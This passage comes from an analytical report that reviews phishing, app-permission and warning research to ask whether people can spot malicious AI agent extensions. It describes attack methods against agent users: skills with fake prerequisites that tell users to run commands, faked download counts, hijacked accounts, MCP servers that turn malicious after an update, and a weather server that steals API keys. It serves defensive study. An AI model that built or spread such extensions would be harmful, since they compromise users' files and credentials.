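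Studies measure success on different scales, so the Leiden researchers converted each result to a common measure called d. This is the difference between the average results with and without training, divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals typically vary). A d of zero means training makes no difference, while a d of 1 means the average trained person does better than about 84 per cent of untrained people.

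Training had a large estimated effect on knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour (d = 1.02, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.46). The estimated effect on behaviour itself was smaller (d = 0.36, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80). Because that interval includes zero, the studies do not establish that training changes behaviour.

A standard formula converts these effect sizes into click rates. If 10 per cent of untrained people click, a d of 0.36 would lower the rate to about 5.5 per cent. The ends of the interval correspond to click rates of 11.6 and 2.5 per cent, so the data are consistent with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. Prümmer and colleagues write that the result shows "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour", but the interval is too wide to support that claim. By the same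 formula, d is about 0.06 for the benefit in San Diego and about 0.22 for the ten-point drop among people who fell for the first email in Florida.

The meta-analysis probably overstates somewhat how well training works. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 33 of the studies measured behaviour, but some of these relied on what participants said they did. The researchers also stopped searching for studies in August 2023, before the San Diego trial and the 2024 Swiss study came out.

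The paper does not identify a better way to train people. Games and presentations had larger effects than group discussions, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Combining several methods did not significantly improve results, nor did teaching people in groups or in person. The researchers suspect that courses fail because they teach every kind of security behaviour in the same way. They recommend designing training around each behaviour separately, but their data do not show whether this would work.

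Quizzes remain a popular way to evaluate training, despite the gap between knowledge and behaviour. In a pilot study in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), people who had used a new interactive course scored 93 on average, compared with 85 for those who had taken a commercial course and 82 for those with no training. The untrained group evidently knew most of the answers already. A quiz about phishing also makes people think about phishing, whereas the Swiss employees said they weren't thinking about it when they clicked.

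### What better training would mean for extensions

If this position is right, a general course on AI security taken weeks earlier would do little to help people spot malicious agent extensions. A short rule shown just before installation, perhaps on the install screen, would do more. The rule might be to stop and ask someone knowledgeable if a skill tells you to download a program or paste a command into Terminal. Of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found in its audit, all but three belonged to the main campaign or used much the same trick, so the rule would have applied to nearly all of them.

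People would also have to practise the rule. Koning and Bullee propose training people against social engineering the way medical schools teach clinical skills, with repetition, continuous assessment and detailed feedback in a controlled setting. A user might work through twenty listings, a few of which contain a fake prerequisite, and find out after each one whether installing it would have been safe. Embedded training offers far less practice, since people get feedback only when they fail. The practice would probably take more than one session, because the exercises in Rozema and Davis's trial, which were part of a single course, added nothing to the videos.

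A first lesson would also teach people who have never heard of malicious skills about them, and knowledge is what training improves most reliably. But a user who installs skills every week would see the same warning each time and might soon stop noticing it.

A quiz could not show whether such training worked. After one lesson, nearly everyone would agree that pasting an unknown command into Terminal is dangerous, but some of the people who installed ClawHavoc's skills would probably have said the same before they found a wallet tracker they wanted.

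## The case that installing software is a different decision

The arguments for and against training both depend on phishing trials measuring the skill people need to spot malicious extensions. An employee who clicks on a fake traffic fine is reacting to an unsolicited message, while a user who installs a wallet tracker went looking for one and chose it from a list. If these are different kinds of decision, the results from San Diego and Florida are a poor guide to agent extensions, whether or not they support training.

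Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Antiy CERT made part of it in its remark about engineers lowering their guard, and two other security specialists have made other parts. The rest is inference from how the two tasks work.

### The two tasks compared

| | Phishing email | Agent extension |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The attacker, by sending a message | Usually the user, by searching for a tool |
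| How often the decision comes up | Many emails a day, few of them phishing | Now and then, for most people |
| Time available | Seconds, often with a false deadline | As long as the user likes |
| Visible signs | Sender, link and wording | Publisher, description, reviews, download count and often the files themselves |
| Whether mistakes come to light | At once in a simulation, later or never in a real attack | Perhaps never, if the extension also does its job |
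| How long the harm lasts | Often until the victim changes a password | At least until someone removes the extension |

Several of these differences favour the installer. Nobody sets a deadline, so a user can read the listing twice, look up the publisher or ask a colleague. A user who rejects one wallet tracker can also pick another, whereas an employee who ignores every slightly odd email will sooner or later miss a real one from HR. And someone choosing a tool is at least thinking about it, unlike the Swiss employees who were hurrying through their inboxes.

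The warning signs can also be easy to see. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes a malicious skill that reached ClawHub's front page with instructions to run a one-line command, much like ClawHavoc's. The article suggests that experienced developers would have spotted the danger at once, but it has no data on whether they did. On this reasoning, phishing trials underestimate what people can do, because they test people when they are most distracted.

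Other differences help the attacker. Attackers can design an extension to offer something users already want. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that promised "advanced caching and compression" to developers who were probably tired of slow tools. A request that would look strange in an unexpected email can seem reasonable when it comes from an extension the user has been searching for. The usual advice to distrust unsolicited messages doesn't help here, because the user went looking for the extension.

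Attackers can also fake some of the evidence a careful user would check, such as ClawHub's download counts. Two months before Silverfort's test, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, used a script to add 4,000 false downloads to "What Would Elon Do?", a harmless skill for Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped the experiment, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*.

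A real attacker could take over an established developer's account instead. O'Reilly describes this as "hijacking trust they've already placed in someone else" in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. An extension from a hijacked account has the right name and history and genuine reviews, whereas an email that imitates a colleague often has the wrong address somewhere.

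Reading the files is the most thorough check, but few people seem to do it. In an August 2026 guide to securing plug-ins for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, Benjamin Kapner of Red Hat writes that most developers install plug-ins without reading a line of source code, though he gives no figures. He adds that a thorough 200-line skill with three lines for stealing data still reads like a good skill.

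Kapner's main support for this view is that one installation can permit a chain of actions the user never approves individually. A skill can call a command, which can run a script, which can contact an MCP server. As Kapner puts it, "They consented to an install." Some plug-ins also contain commands that run at the start of every session, before the user types anything. An employee who gives a password to a fake login page can change it after discovering the mistake, but a phishing email that delivers malware can do damage as lasting as a malicious plug-in's.

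Users can't learn from a bad choice unless they find out it was bad, which is harder with an extension. The two malicious Polymarket tools that Koi found did what they promised, so their users had no reason to regret installing them. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarises a related point from the security company Noma, that defenders can log what an agent sends to an MCP server and what comes back, but if an agent with several skills deletes a file, they can only guess which skill's instructions led to it.

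Registries may be slow to supply the missing feedback. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024) found that Google took months or even years to remove browser extensions that broke the rules of its Chrome Web Store. Antivirus engines recognised only 1 per cent of the extensions that the store had classed as malware, so a user who scanned one before installing it would usually have received no warning.

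A rug pull is easier with an MCP server than with a skill. Noma points out that a skill usually changes only when the user updates it, whereas an agent set to use the latest version of a server downloads the newest release each time it loads.

### What people look at before installing an app

Phone apps are the best-studied version of this choice. In 2011, Android listed everything an app would be able to reach, and the user could either accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether users read the list. They surveyed 308 Android users and then watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security.

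In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. The proportion was almost the same among the 24 people observed installing apps. Four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Of the 302 survey respondents who answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, only eight got all three right.

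Most of those users did read reviews before downloading, including 71 per cent of those surveyed and 22 of the 25 people in the observed group. Six of the 25 had used reviews to find out what a permission meant or why an app requested it. Felt and colleagues saw some hope in this, because about a fifth of the group noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well, and could have warned everyone else. O'Reilly's experiment shows a weakness in relying on other users, because a script generated some of the apparent user activity on ClawHub.

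Android later began asking for sensitive permissions one at a time, when an app first needed them. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded how people responded to these requests on their own phones. Their 1,719 participants, from ten countries and territories, made 36,152 decisions in 30 days and refused 16.7 per cent of the time.

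Participants refused 26.9 per cent of the requests that surprised them, compared with 12.2 per cent of those they had expected. This is the best evidence here that ordinary users notice when software requests something that doesn't fit its purpose, as when a weather tool requests the agent's keys.

However, the participants judged better while using the app than when installing it. The app never requested most of the permissions they predicted at installation. They refused 14.2 per cent of the requests they had not predicted at installation and 10.2 per cent of those they had, a much smaller gap. Someone installing a skill has to judge it before seeing it work.

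Explanations made people more willing to agree. Participants refused 7.1 per cent of requests that came with a reason and 15.4 per cent of those that did not. The difference remained after Cao and colleagues allowed for variation between apps and between people, which matters because better-made apps may be more likely to give reasons. But the app's developer writes the explanation, and Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. ClawHavoc's "Prerequisites" heading was also an explanation, and it probably worked because it made people more willing to agree.

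Refusing also doesn't show that a person detected a malicious app. Nobody in this study checked which apps were malicious, and the most common reason for refusing was that the person could always agree later. People's understanding of permissions had not improved much since 2011. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which included surveys of 1,559 people, found that only 6.1 per cent accurately understood what groups of permissions covered.

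Installing software may also be more routine than the comparison with email suggests. Cao and colleagues logged 72,214 app installations, or 42 per participant in a month. People who volunteer for a study after seeing a phone advert may install more apps than most, but at that rate few installations can involve much research.

### When the decision is really made

A permission request comes at the end of a longer process of finding, choosing and setting up an app. For *From Discovery to Decisions*, Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American Android users about this process. Many had largely decided whether to trust an app before it requested any permissions. Nine relied on recommendations from friends, family or online communities. One said she did fewer checks on recommended apps because she assumed that her husband or friend had already done them. That assumption would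 be wrong if they had also relied on someone else to check.

Participants could also set caution aside when they needed something. Eight of the 19 described installing apps from outside the official store, sometimes to get a feature they could not find there, and one of them called it a gamble. Nineteen interviews are too few to generalize these counts to the public, and people often make their choices sound more orderly than they were.

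If agent users behave similarly, a rule shown on the install screen, as proposed in the case for better training, may come too late. By then the user has found the skill, liked the description and perhaps seen a colleague use it. A warning in the search results, before the user has settled on a listing, might help more. No study cited here has tested this.

### What people know about browser extensions

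Browser extensions resemble agent extensions more closely than phone apps do. They are small third-party tools, often free, and many can read whatever passes through the program they extend. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021) surveyed 353 browser extension users for *Understanding Users’ Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*. Only 35 per cent remembered seeing a permission dialogue like the one Chrome displays at installation. Of those, 68 per cent said it had influenced their decision. Of the whole sample, 59 per cent had taken no steps to protect their data from their extensions.

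In the sample, 85 per cent used an ad-blocker, but only about one person in ten knew that an ad-blocker can read the passwords typed into websites. Four in ten said it could not, and the rest did not know. People understood that a password manager handles passwords, but they judged each extension by its advertised purpose rather than by what it could access. A user who judges agent extensions the same way would see a YouTube summariser as something that handles videos, when it can reach every file and account open to the agent.

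Permission lists don't correct the mistake very well, because harmless and harmful extensions request the same permissions. Of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions, 47 requested access to the user's data on all websites, so a user who refused every extension with that permission could have installed only three of them.

The dialogue's wording made a small difference to what people understood. Kariryaa and colleagues showed each participant the dialogue from Chrome, Firefox or Safari, chosen at random, and scored their knowledge of what the extension could do from −5 to +5. The average was 1.69 before anyone saw a dialogue, and afterwards it was 2.60 for Chrome, 2.16 for Firefox and 1.29 for Safari. Only Safari's dialogue mentioned passwords and credit cards, but it described only reading pages, and most of the scored questions were about changing pages. People seem to have taken the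 text literally, so a vivid warning about one danger may leave them less alert to others.

### Look-alike software packages

Developers make a similar decision when they install packages, the ready-made code from which they build programs. They usually type a short command containing the package's name, and the computer fetches whatever has that name. Typosquatting is the trick of registering a nearly correct name, such as "reqeusts" for the popular package "requests". *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) explains that the wrong name can come from a typing error, a faulty tutorial, or a language model that invents one.

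For his bachelor's thesis, Nikolai Tschacher measured how well this works. Between November 2015 and January 2016, he uploaded harmless packages with misspelled names to three public registries, for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. Each package reported back when it ran. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, 17,289 computers ran the packages 45,334 times in under three months, and about half of the confirmed installations ran with administrator rights. Two of the computers belonged to the American military. IQT's *Bewear Python typosquatting is about more than typos* describes a later case. Someone at the software company HashiCorp registered thousands of near-miss Python names to keep them from attackers, and recorded over 540,000 downloads in about two years. Some of those downloads probably came from automated copying rather than from people.

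These experiments show that technical skill does not prevent typing mistakes, which matters for the 29 ClawHavoc listings that imitated the name of ClawHub's own tool. They are weaker evidence about judgement, because a developer who mistypes a name has not looked at a listing and been fooled by it. Installers are supposed to have time and the chance to check, but this developer does not use them because they do not know there is anything to check. The totals also do not give a failure rate, since nobody counted how many developers typed the names correctly.

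### Warnings that changed behaviour

Browser security warnings are the main exception to this discouraging record. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw in everyday browsing. Users turned back at most of the warnings about malware and phishing sites, continuing past a tenth of them in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome.

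The design of a warning strongly affected whether people heeded it. When a browser could not confirm that a connection was secure, Firefox users ignored a third of the warnings and Chrome users ignored 70 per cent. Felt and other colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning so that the safe choice stood out and the way past the warning was harder to find. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes a field experiment in which nearly 30 per cent more users stayed safe with the new design. Felt and her colleagues had also hoped that people would understand the new warning better, but the redesign did not achieve this.

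This success may be hard to copy for extensions. A browser shows a malware warning when it already has evidence against a site, so the warning is rare and usually right. Android's old permission list appeared for about 90 per cent of apps, nearly all of them harmless. In the 2012 study, ten people knew about the list but ignored it, and three of them said they used to read it but had given up. A registry with good evidence that a skill is malicious can remove it, so warnings would be most useful for doubtful cases, such as a new skill from an unknown publisher with instructions for the user to run an outside program, provided that few harmless skills include such instructions.

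### Approving what an agent does

Users of AI agents also make security decisions after installation. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had switched these requests off. Users accepted 93 per cent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

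A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. To test how people respond to an unsafe one, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more approval requests. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. This is understandable, because if 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a person who approves all of them is almost always right and finishes sooner. Many users also stop the requests from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had at some time bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't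 ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

Habituation can't be the whole explanation, though, since five out of six testers missed the dangerous command even early on. They had little to lose because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, and some may not have understood the command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic checker as a replacement for human approval. It reported that the checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' one-in-six catch rate may not hold for people guarding their own files, but it would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on it.

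The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often, are written in plain language, and concern something the user cares about. The same is true of installing an extension, which supports the view that people give it more thought than a routine click. But users presumably reject most plans because they want something different, not because they suspect an attack, so this kind of scrutiny would not catch a malicious skill that offers exactly what they want.

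If a user tells an agent to find and install a suitable skill, the installation may come up as just another command to approve, after fifty or more others. Installing software is then no longer a separate kind of decision, and the approval figures apply directly.

### The closest match

The research on browser extensions is the closest match to picking a skill from a registry. In both cases, a person wants a benefit, chooses from a public store, and gives a stranger's software lasting access to sensitive accounts. This is also some of the thinnest evidence, because Kariryaa and colleagues asked people what they remembered and believed but did not watch them choose. The Android studies recorded real behaviour, but Android tells users what each app can access and enforces those limits. A skill inherits whatever access the agent already has, so there may be no list of permissions to read.

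The case for treating installation as a different decision is therefore partly right. A click rate from a hospital inbox can't be applied to ClawHub, but that doesn't mean people are safer there. About 10 per cent of the San Diego staff clicked in a typical month, while 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. The two figures measure different things, but they don't support the idea that phishing trials make people look worse than they are. The more hopeful findings, on unexpected permissions and browser warnings, come from situations in which the software highlighted something specific at the right moment.

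The studies closer to this question don't count the people who saw a malicious listing and turned it down. O'Reilly and Tschacher each put deceptive software in front of real developers and recorded who ran it, but neither could tell how many had noticed something wrong and moved on. The phishing trials are less closely related to the problem, but they do have the equivalent count for phishing emails.

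## Whether resistance to one deception carries over to another

Using phishing trials to predict how people will handle malicious extensions assumes that what people learn about one kind of deception transfers to another. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. They have mostly measured related things, such as whether people who resist one lure also resist another, and how long a warning about scams keeps working.

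### Clues and stories

Whether resistance to phishing carries over depends partly on how people resist it. Looking for misspellings and odd sender addresses helps little on a registry page, which has no sender address and may be spelled perfectly, but asking whether a request makes sense is possible almost anywhere.

The Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates how hard a phishing email is to recognise by scoring these two things separately. A rater counts the cues, which are visible signs of fraud such as spelling mistakes, suspicious links and inconsistent formatting, and records them as few, some or many. The rater then judges how well the story fits the recipient's work, which NIST calls premise alignment, as weak, medium or strong. A fake supplier's invoice fits an accounts clerk's work much better than a nurse's. The two ratings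 together give a difficulty level, and even an email with some cues counts as "very difficult" if its alignment is strong.

Rozema and Davis used the scale in their trial of compulsory courses. The company's security staff rated 19 phishing emails, which the company then sent at random. Employees clicked on 7.0 per cent of the easy emails, 8.7 per cent of the medium ones and 15.0 per cent of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis point out that a company could reach a target click rate of about 2 per cent just by sending easy emails.

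Difficulty explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who clicked, partly because most people clicked on nothing. The scale is therefore much better at ranking emails than at predicting what a particular person will do. The most important distinction for extensions is between cues and story. The trial can't separate their effects, because the hard emails had both fewer cues and better-fitting stories than the easy ones.

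A larger study found less support for the scale. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analysed 96 simulated phishing campaigns at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries, with 68,742 delivered emails. They concluded that difficulty mattered less than other features of an email. Their figures vary considerably with the method of averaging.

| Difficulty on the Phish Scale | Clicks as a share of all emails | Average click rate per campaign |
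|---|---|---|
| Least difficult | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Moderately to least difficult | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Moderately difficult | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Very difficult | 11.4% | 14.8% |

The moderately difficult emails did worst in the middle column, which large campaigns dominate. The right-hand column counts every campaign equally, and its click rate rises with difficulty, much as Rozema and Davis found. Neither column is a fair test of the difficulty scale. Only two of the emails went to several organisations, so differences in click rate between emails may be due to the employers.

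The story in an email affected click rates more than its difficulty rating did. Employees clicked on 12.5 per cent of emails about a limited offer or event, but on only 3.3 per cent of those about a compromised account. Account warnings were also the weakest lures in San Diego. People may have seen this story so often that they distrust it, without becoming harder to deceive in general. The San Diego lessons can't fully explain the low click rate there, because the control group also resisted account warnings.

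NIST has since tried to test the cues themselves. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues worked with Walmart's security researchers to test 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees for a conference poster, *Phish Out of Water* (2026). The click rate was 7.22 per cent and the reporting rate 16.81 per cent. Nearly 3,000 employees answered a follow-up survey, and its preliminary results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. People may notice every type equally well or hardly notice any, and only a comparison with emails that had no cues could show which. Still, the result gives no reason to think that training staff on one type of cue would protect them better than training them on another.

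### Personalised phishing written by AI

Attackers can now tailor phishing messages to each recipient and still send them to thousands of people. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps attackers, in an experiment covering 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany.

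The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses. Language models turned the first five search results into a short profile, picked a suitable sender from a set of invented ones, and wrote an email based on both, such as a conference invitation or an offer to collaborate. This cost about three cents per email. The researchers generated an email for each of these 4,010 employees but sent only 3,310, because they used the remaining people for comparisons.

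Recipients clicked on 10.0 per cent of the personalised AI emails, compared with 3.7 per cent for a generic email written by AI and 4.1 per cent for one written by a person. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and recipients clicked on 24.2 per cent of those.

The paper reports that AI personalisation raised the click rate 2.74-fold. That probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who may use email differently from their colleagues. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public information, and roughly 6 per cent clicked. Among comparable people, then, personalisation raised the click rate about 1.8-fold, although the check groups were small.

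More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7 per cent among people with the least public information and 6.3 per cent among those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase a long profile until few concrete details remained. These were small open models that ran on a single graphics card, so an attacker with a current commercial model could probably do better.

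Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, in which AI had already caught up with human experts. Personalised emails drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients whether an expert or an AI system had written them, compared with 12 per cent for the control emails. The 101 participants were split into four groups of about 25, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between personalised and control emails is too wide to be due to chance.

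The Braunschweig results are also relevant to transfer because the employees had been trained and warned. The university ran regular phishing exercises, and a week before the first email it told everyone that another was coming and linked to training material. The generic email written by a person was a password-reset message like those in earlier exercises. Its click rate was 4.1 per cent, compared with 5.3 and 7.0 per cent for two similar messages in 2024. Czybik and colleagues think staff may have become better at recognising such templates, but add that holidays and disused accounts could also explain the drop.

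If staff did learn to recognise password-reset emails, that protected them much less against a personalised conference invitation, even in the same inbox and within weeks of a warning. This isn't a clean test of transfer, because every group was briefed and the personalised emails may have been harder to spot. Still, a registry listing is less like a password-reset email than a conference invitation is, so the training may help even less there.

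Advice to watch for urgency may not transfer either. In a survey completed by 19 of the people who clicked, those who had received a personalised AI email reported feeling little pressure to click. This is weak evidence because so few people chose to respond, but ClawHavoc's listings also had no deadlines.

### Requests by phone and in person

Pretexting by phone is the best-studied case of deception outside the inbox, and criminals use it often. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from 2025. Attackers used pretexting to get in in 6 per cent of them and phishing in 16 per cent. Pretexting's share is larger among social-engineering incidents alone. In the previous year's edition, it featured in 30 per cent of these and phishing in 57 per cent, according to DomainTools. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach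 Hits Six Million Dollars* summarises IBM's figures for the year to February 2026, in which voice and text-message phishing accounted for 17 per cent of attacks and other social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff, for 13 per cent.

None of these figures is a count of attacks like ClawHavoc. Verizon mostly uses "pretexting" for cases in which an attacker interacts with the victim, usually by phone. It classes fake downloads and ClickFix pages as "baiting". ClickFix made up about 2.7 per cent of the attacks that security software blocked in the browser.

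Verizon found a median failure rate of about 2 per cent in simulated phone and text message attacks, compared with 1.4 per cent in simulated email attacks. It concludes that these channels need different training, but it had data on only 35 phone and text campaigns, compared with 8,395 email campaigns.

One phone experiment used almost the same request as ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students call 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The caller said the person's computer was sending spam, that this was nothing to be ashamed of, and that three other people had already fixed the same problem that morning. The caller then asked the person to download a program from a web address that included the university's name, run it, and read out a code.

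Some departments had received a warning one or two weeks earlier. It consisted of an emailed leaflet on how scammers work and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests. The results appear to show a strong effect that soon vanished:

| Warning | People called | Ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| None, or none remembered | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

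With groups of eleven, if two more of the people warned a week earlier had run the program, their group's rate would have risen from 9 to 27 per cent. The researchers' test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the unwarned and one-week groups about 3 times in 100. An exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 6 in 100. The comparison was also not fully random, because anyone who could not recall the leaflet or card holder counted as unwarned.

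Sorting people this way should have made the warning look more effective than it was, because it kept only those who had paid attention. Yet six of the eleven people in the two-week group still ran the program, though all eleven remembered the material. People can evidently remember a warning without thinking of it when a friendly caller offers to fix a problem. Bullée and colleagues suggest the leaflet may have been too abstract for people to connect it with the call.

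In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, the same team sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their keys. A leaflet and a reminder significantly reduced the number who handed them over. A request for a door key has no spelling mistakes or suspicious links, so this is some evidence that a warning can work without technical clues. But the researchers designed the warning for this kind of attack, so the experiment does not show that a lesson about email would have had the same effect. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) summarizes the whole series of experiments as showing that education works if not too much time passes before the attack.

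Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 people at a university that they would receive a scam call within three months, then called each of them using one of 27 scripts. A large fraction still fell for the scam, even though they had been told to expect it and did not have to apply a lesson from one channel to another.

Warnings given during a scam call might avoid the problem of fading. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), researchers cold-called blind and sighted participants with fake offers about interest rates or fake problems with Social Security. Some calls came with a brief spoken warning, some with a warning that also explained what gave the scam away, and some with no warning. The researchers concluded that both blind and sighted users heed spoken warnings.

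*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) is less encouraging. Thirty people received a single warning about a staged voice-phishing scam and 30 received none. The warned group was slightly more suspicious over the course of the scam (d = 0.25), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and 60 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers think that one warning wears off as a caller moves from step to step. Installing a skill usually takes less time and fewer steps than a scam call, so a warning may wear off less.

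### Clicking again on similar emails

Records of how the same people respond to many different lures can show how specific their weaknesses are. In the university records that Hydari and colleagues analysed, clicking on one email and receiving the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on how similar the two emails were.

To measure how similar two emails were, the researchers recorded which of five tactics each one used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, or a reference to the recipient's own organisation. They then divided the number of tactics the two emails shared by the number that appeared in either. If one email used authority and urgency and the next used urgency and curiosity, the pair would score 1/3.

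When two successive emails shared no tactics, clicking on the first raised the chance of clicking on the second by 4.1 points. The increase was 7.0 points at the average similarity of 0.475 and 11.1 points when the tactics were identical. These figures come from the statistical model behind the higher of the two overall estimates, so the true increases may all be smaller. The pattern suggests that people have a general tendency to click but are also more vulnerable to some tactics than others. For example, someone who falls for an urgent message about an account is more likely to fall for another of the same kind than for an intriguing attachment.

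This result concerns repeated clicking, not the transfer of skill. The records can't isolate what the lessons taught, and people who never clicked received no lesson. The data also end in February 2020, before language models could write a personal email to each recipient. Hydari and colleagues did not test whether resistance is specific to certain lures, so that can't be assumed even if weakness is.

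Much of the repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees, some of whom are more likely to click, whether because of their job, their habits or how much email they get. The lower estimate implies that these differences explain 85 to 90 per cent of what looks like an effect of the previous click, while the higher estimate allows for a larger effect from the click itself. Nobody knows whether the same people would also be more likely to install a malicious skill. Many skill users are developers, whose risky habits may have little to do with email.

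The design of the lesson page also seemed to matter. A click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 points when the page had none of the features the researchers recorded. The increase was 1.3 points if the page explained how the email had exploited the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts, and 0.1 points if it also urged people to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email itself were associated with slightly more repeat clicking.

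These differences fit the idea that a page explaining why people fell for an email might help them with the next, different-looking one more than a page dissecting the email itself. The evidence for this is thin because the university did not assign the pages at random, and every email whose page discussed emotions or shortcuts also used curiosity as a tactic. Curiosity lures led to less repeat clicking anyway, so the better results may be due to the emails and not the pages. Even at its best, the page only cancelled out the increase in clicking and did not make people who had clicked safer than if they had never clicked.

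### What can be assumed about extensions

The clues that most phishing lessons teach are the knowledge least likely to transfer. A skill's listing has no sender address to check, and its links may lead to GitHub, as ClawHavoc's did. However, people who have learned to check web addresses letter by letter for misspelled company names might also notice "cllawhub". That habit could help with only 29 of the listings Koi found, and only if the user reads the name before installing the skill.

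A rule about the request itself is more likely to carry over. The caller in the Twente experiment and the attackers behind the ClawHavoc listings both tried to get people to run an unknown program, and both gave a helpful-sounding reason. Someone who has learned to check with a colleague before running anything a stranger recommends could apply that rule to a phone call, an email or a skill. But most phishing lessons are about links and passwords, so many trained employees may never have learned such a rule. If the Twente results are right, the rule would also need repeating every week or so, but a user might install a skill months after the last lesson.

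The malicious weather tool that Koi found made no unusual request, so no rule about requests would have helped people spot it. To spot a tool like that, people would need to be able to read its code, which phishing training doesn't try to teach.

Deception probably works better in both settings when it matches what the target is already doing. Phishing emails that match the recipient's work fool more people than emails that don't, and people who search a registry are already looking for something a malicious listing can claim to offer. On the Phish Scale, a tidy listing with a plausible prerequisite would rate as "very difficult" to detect, because it has few cues and aligns closely with what the user expects. NIST designed the scale for email and nobody has validated it for extensions, so this rating can't be turned into a failure rate. It does suggest that results for the most convincing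 phishing emails are more relevant to extensions than the average across all phishing emails.

An organisation that has trained its staff against phishing should therefore plan as if that training gives no protection against malicious extensions. It may give a little, but nobody has measured how much. Lessons written specifically for extensions would not depend on skills carrying over from email.

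## Whether people can recognise a malicious extension

Training people to spot malicious extensions can only work if there are signs they can notice. In one small study, *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether people notice them. They built a mock registry of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose from it.

### Choosing from 13 servers

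Each server in the mock registry had a description, source code and set-up instructions, as on a real site. The malicious ones looked legitimate but contained subtle signs of what they did. One offered weather reports but also stole the user's API keys, the codes that let a program use paid services.

Participants first picked servers for a trip-planning agent, without being told that any were malicious. They chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 participants chose at least one malicious server. The researchers then told them that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to identify those four. One person found all four and eight found none. Finally, the researchers revealed the four and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four correctly, and only one person could explain the server built to turn malicious in a later update.

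The first two results are close to what guessing would produce. Someone who picked three of the 13 servers at random would include a malicious one 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent observed. People weren't choosing at random, since a weather service suits a travel planner better than a document manager does, and this may have drawn them towards a malicious server.

In the second task, the individual scores add up to 23 malicious servers found out of a possible 80, or 29 per cent. Naming four servers at random would find 31 per cent on average. (The paper's introduction counts eight harmless servers, not nine, in which case guessing would find 33 per cent.)

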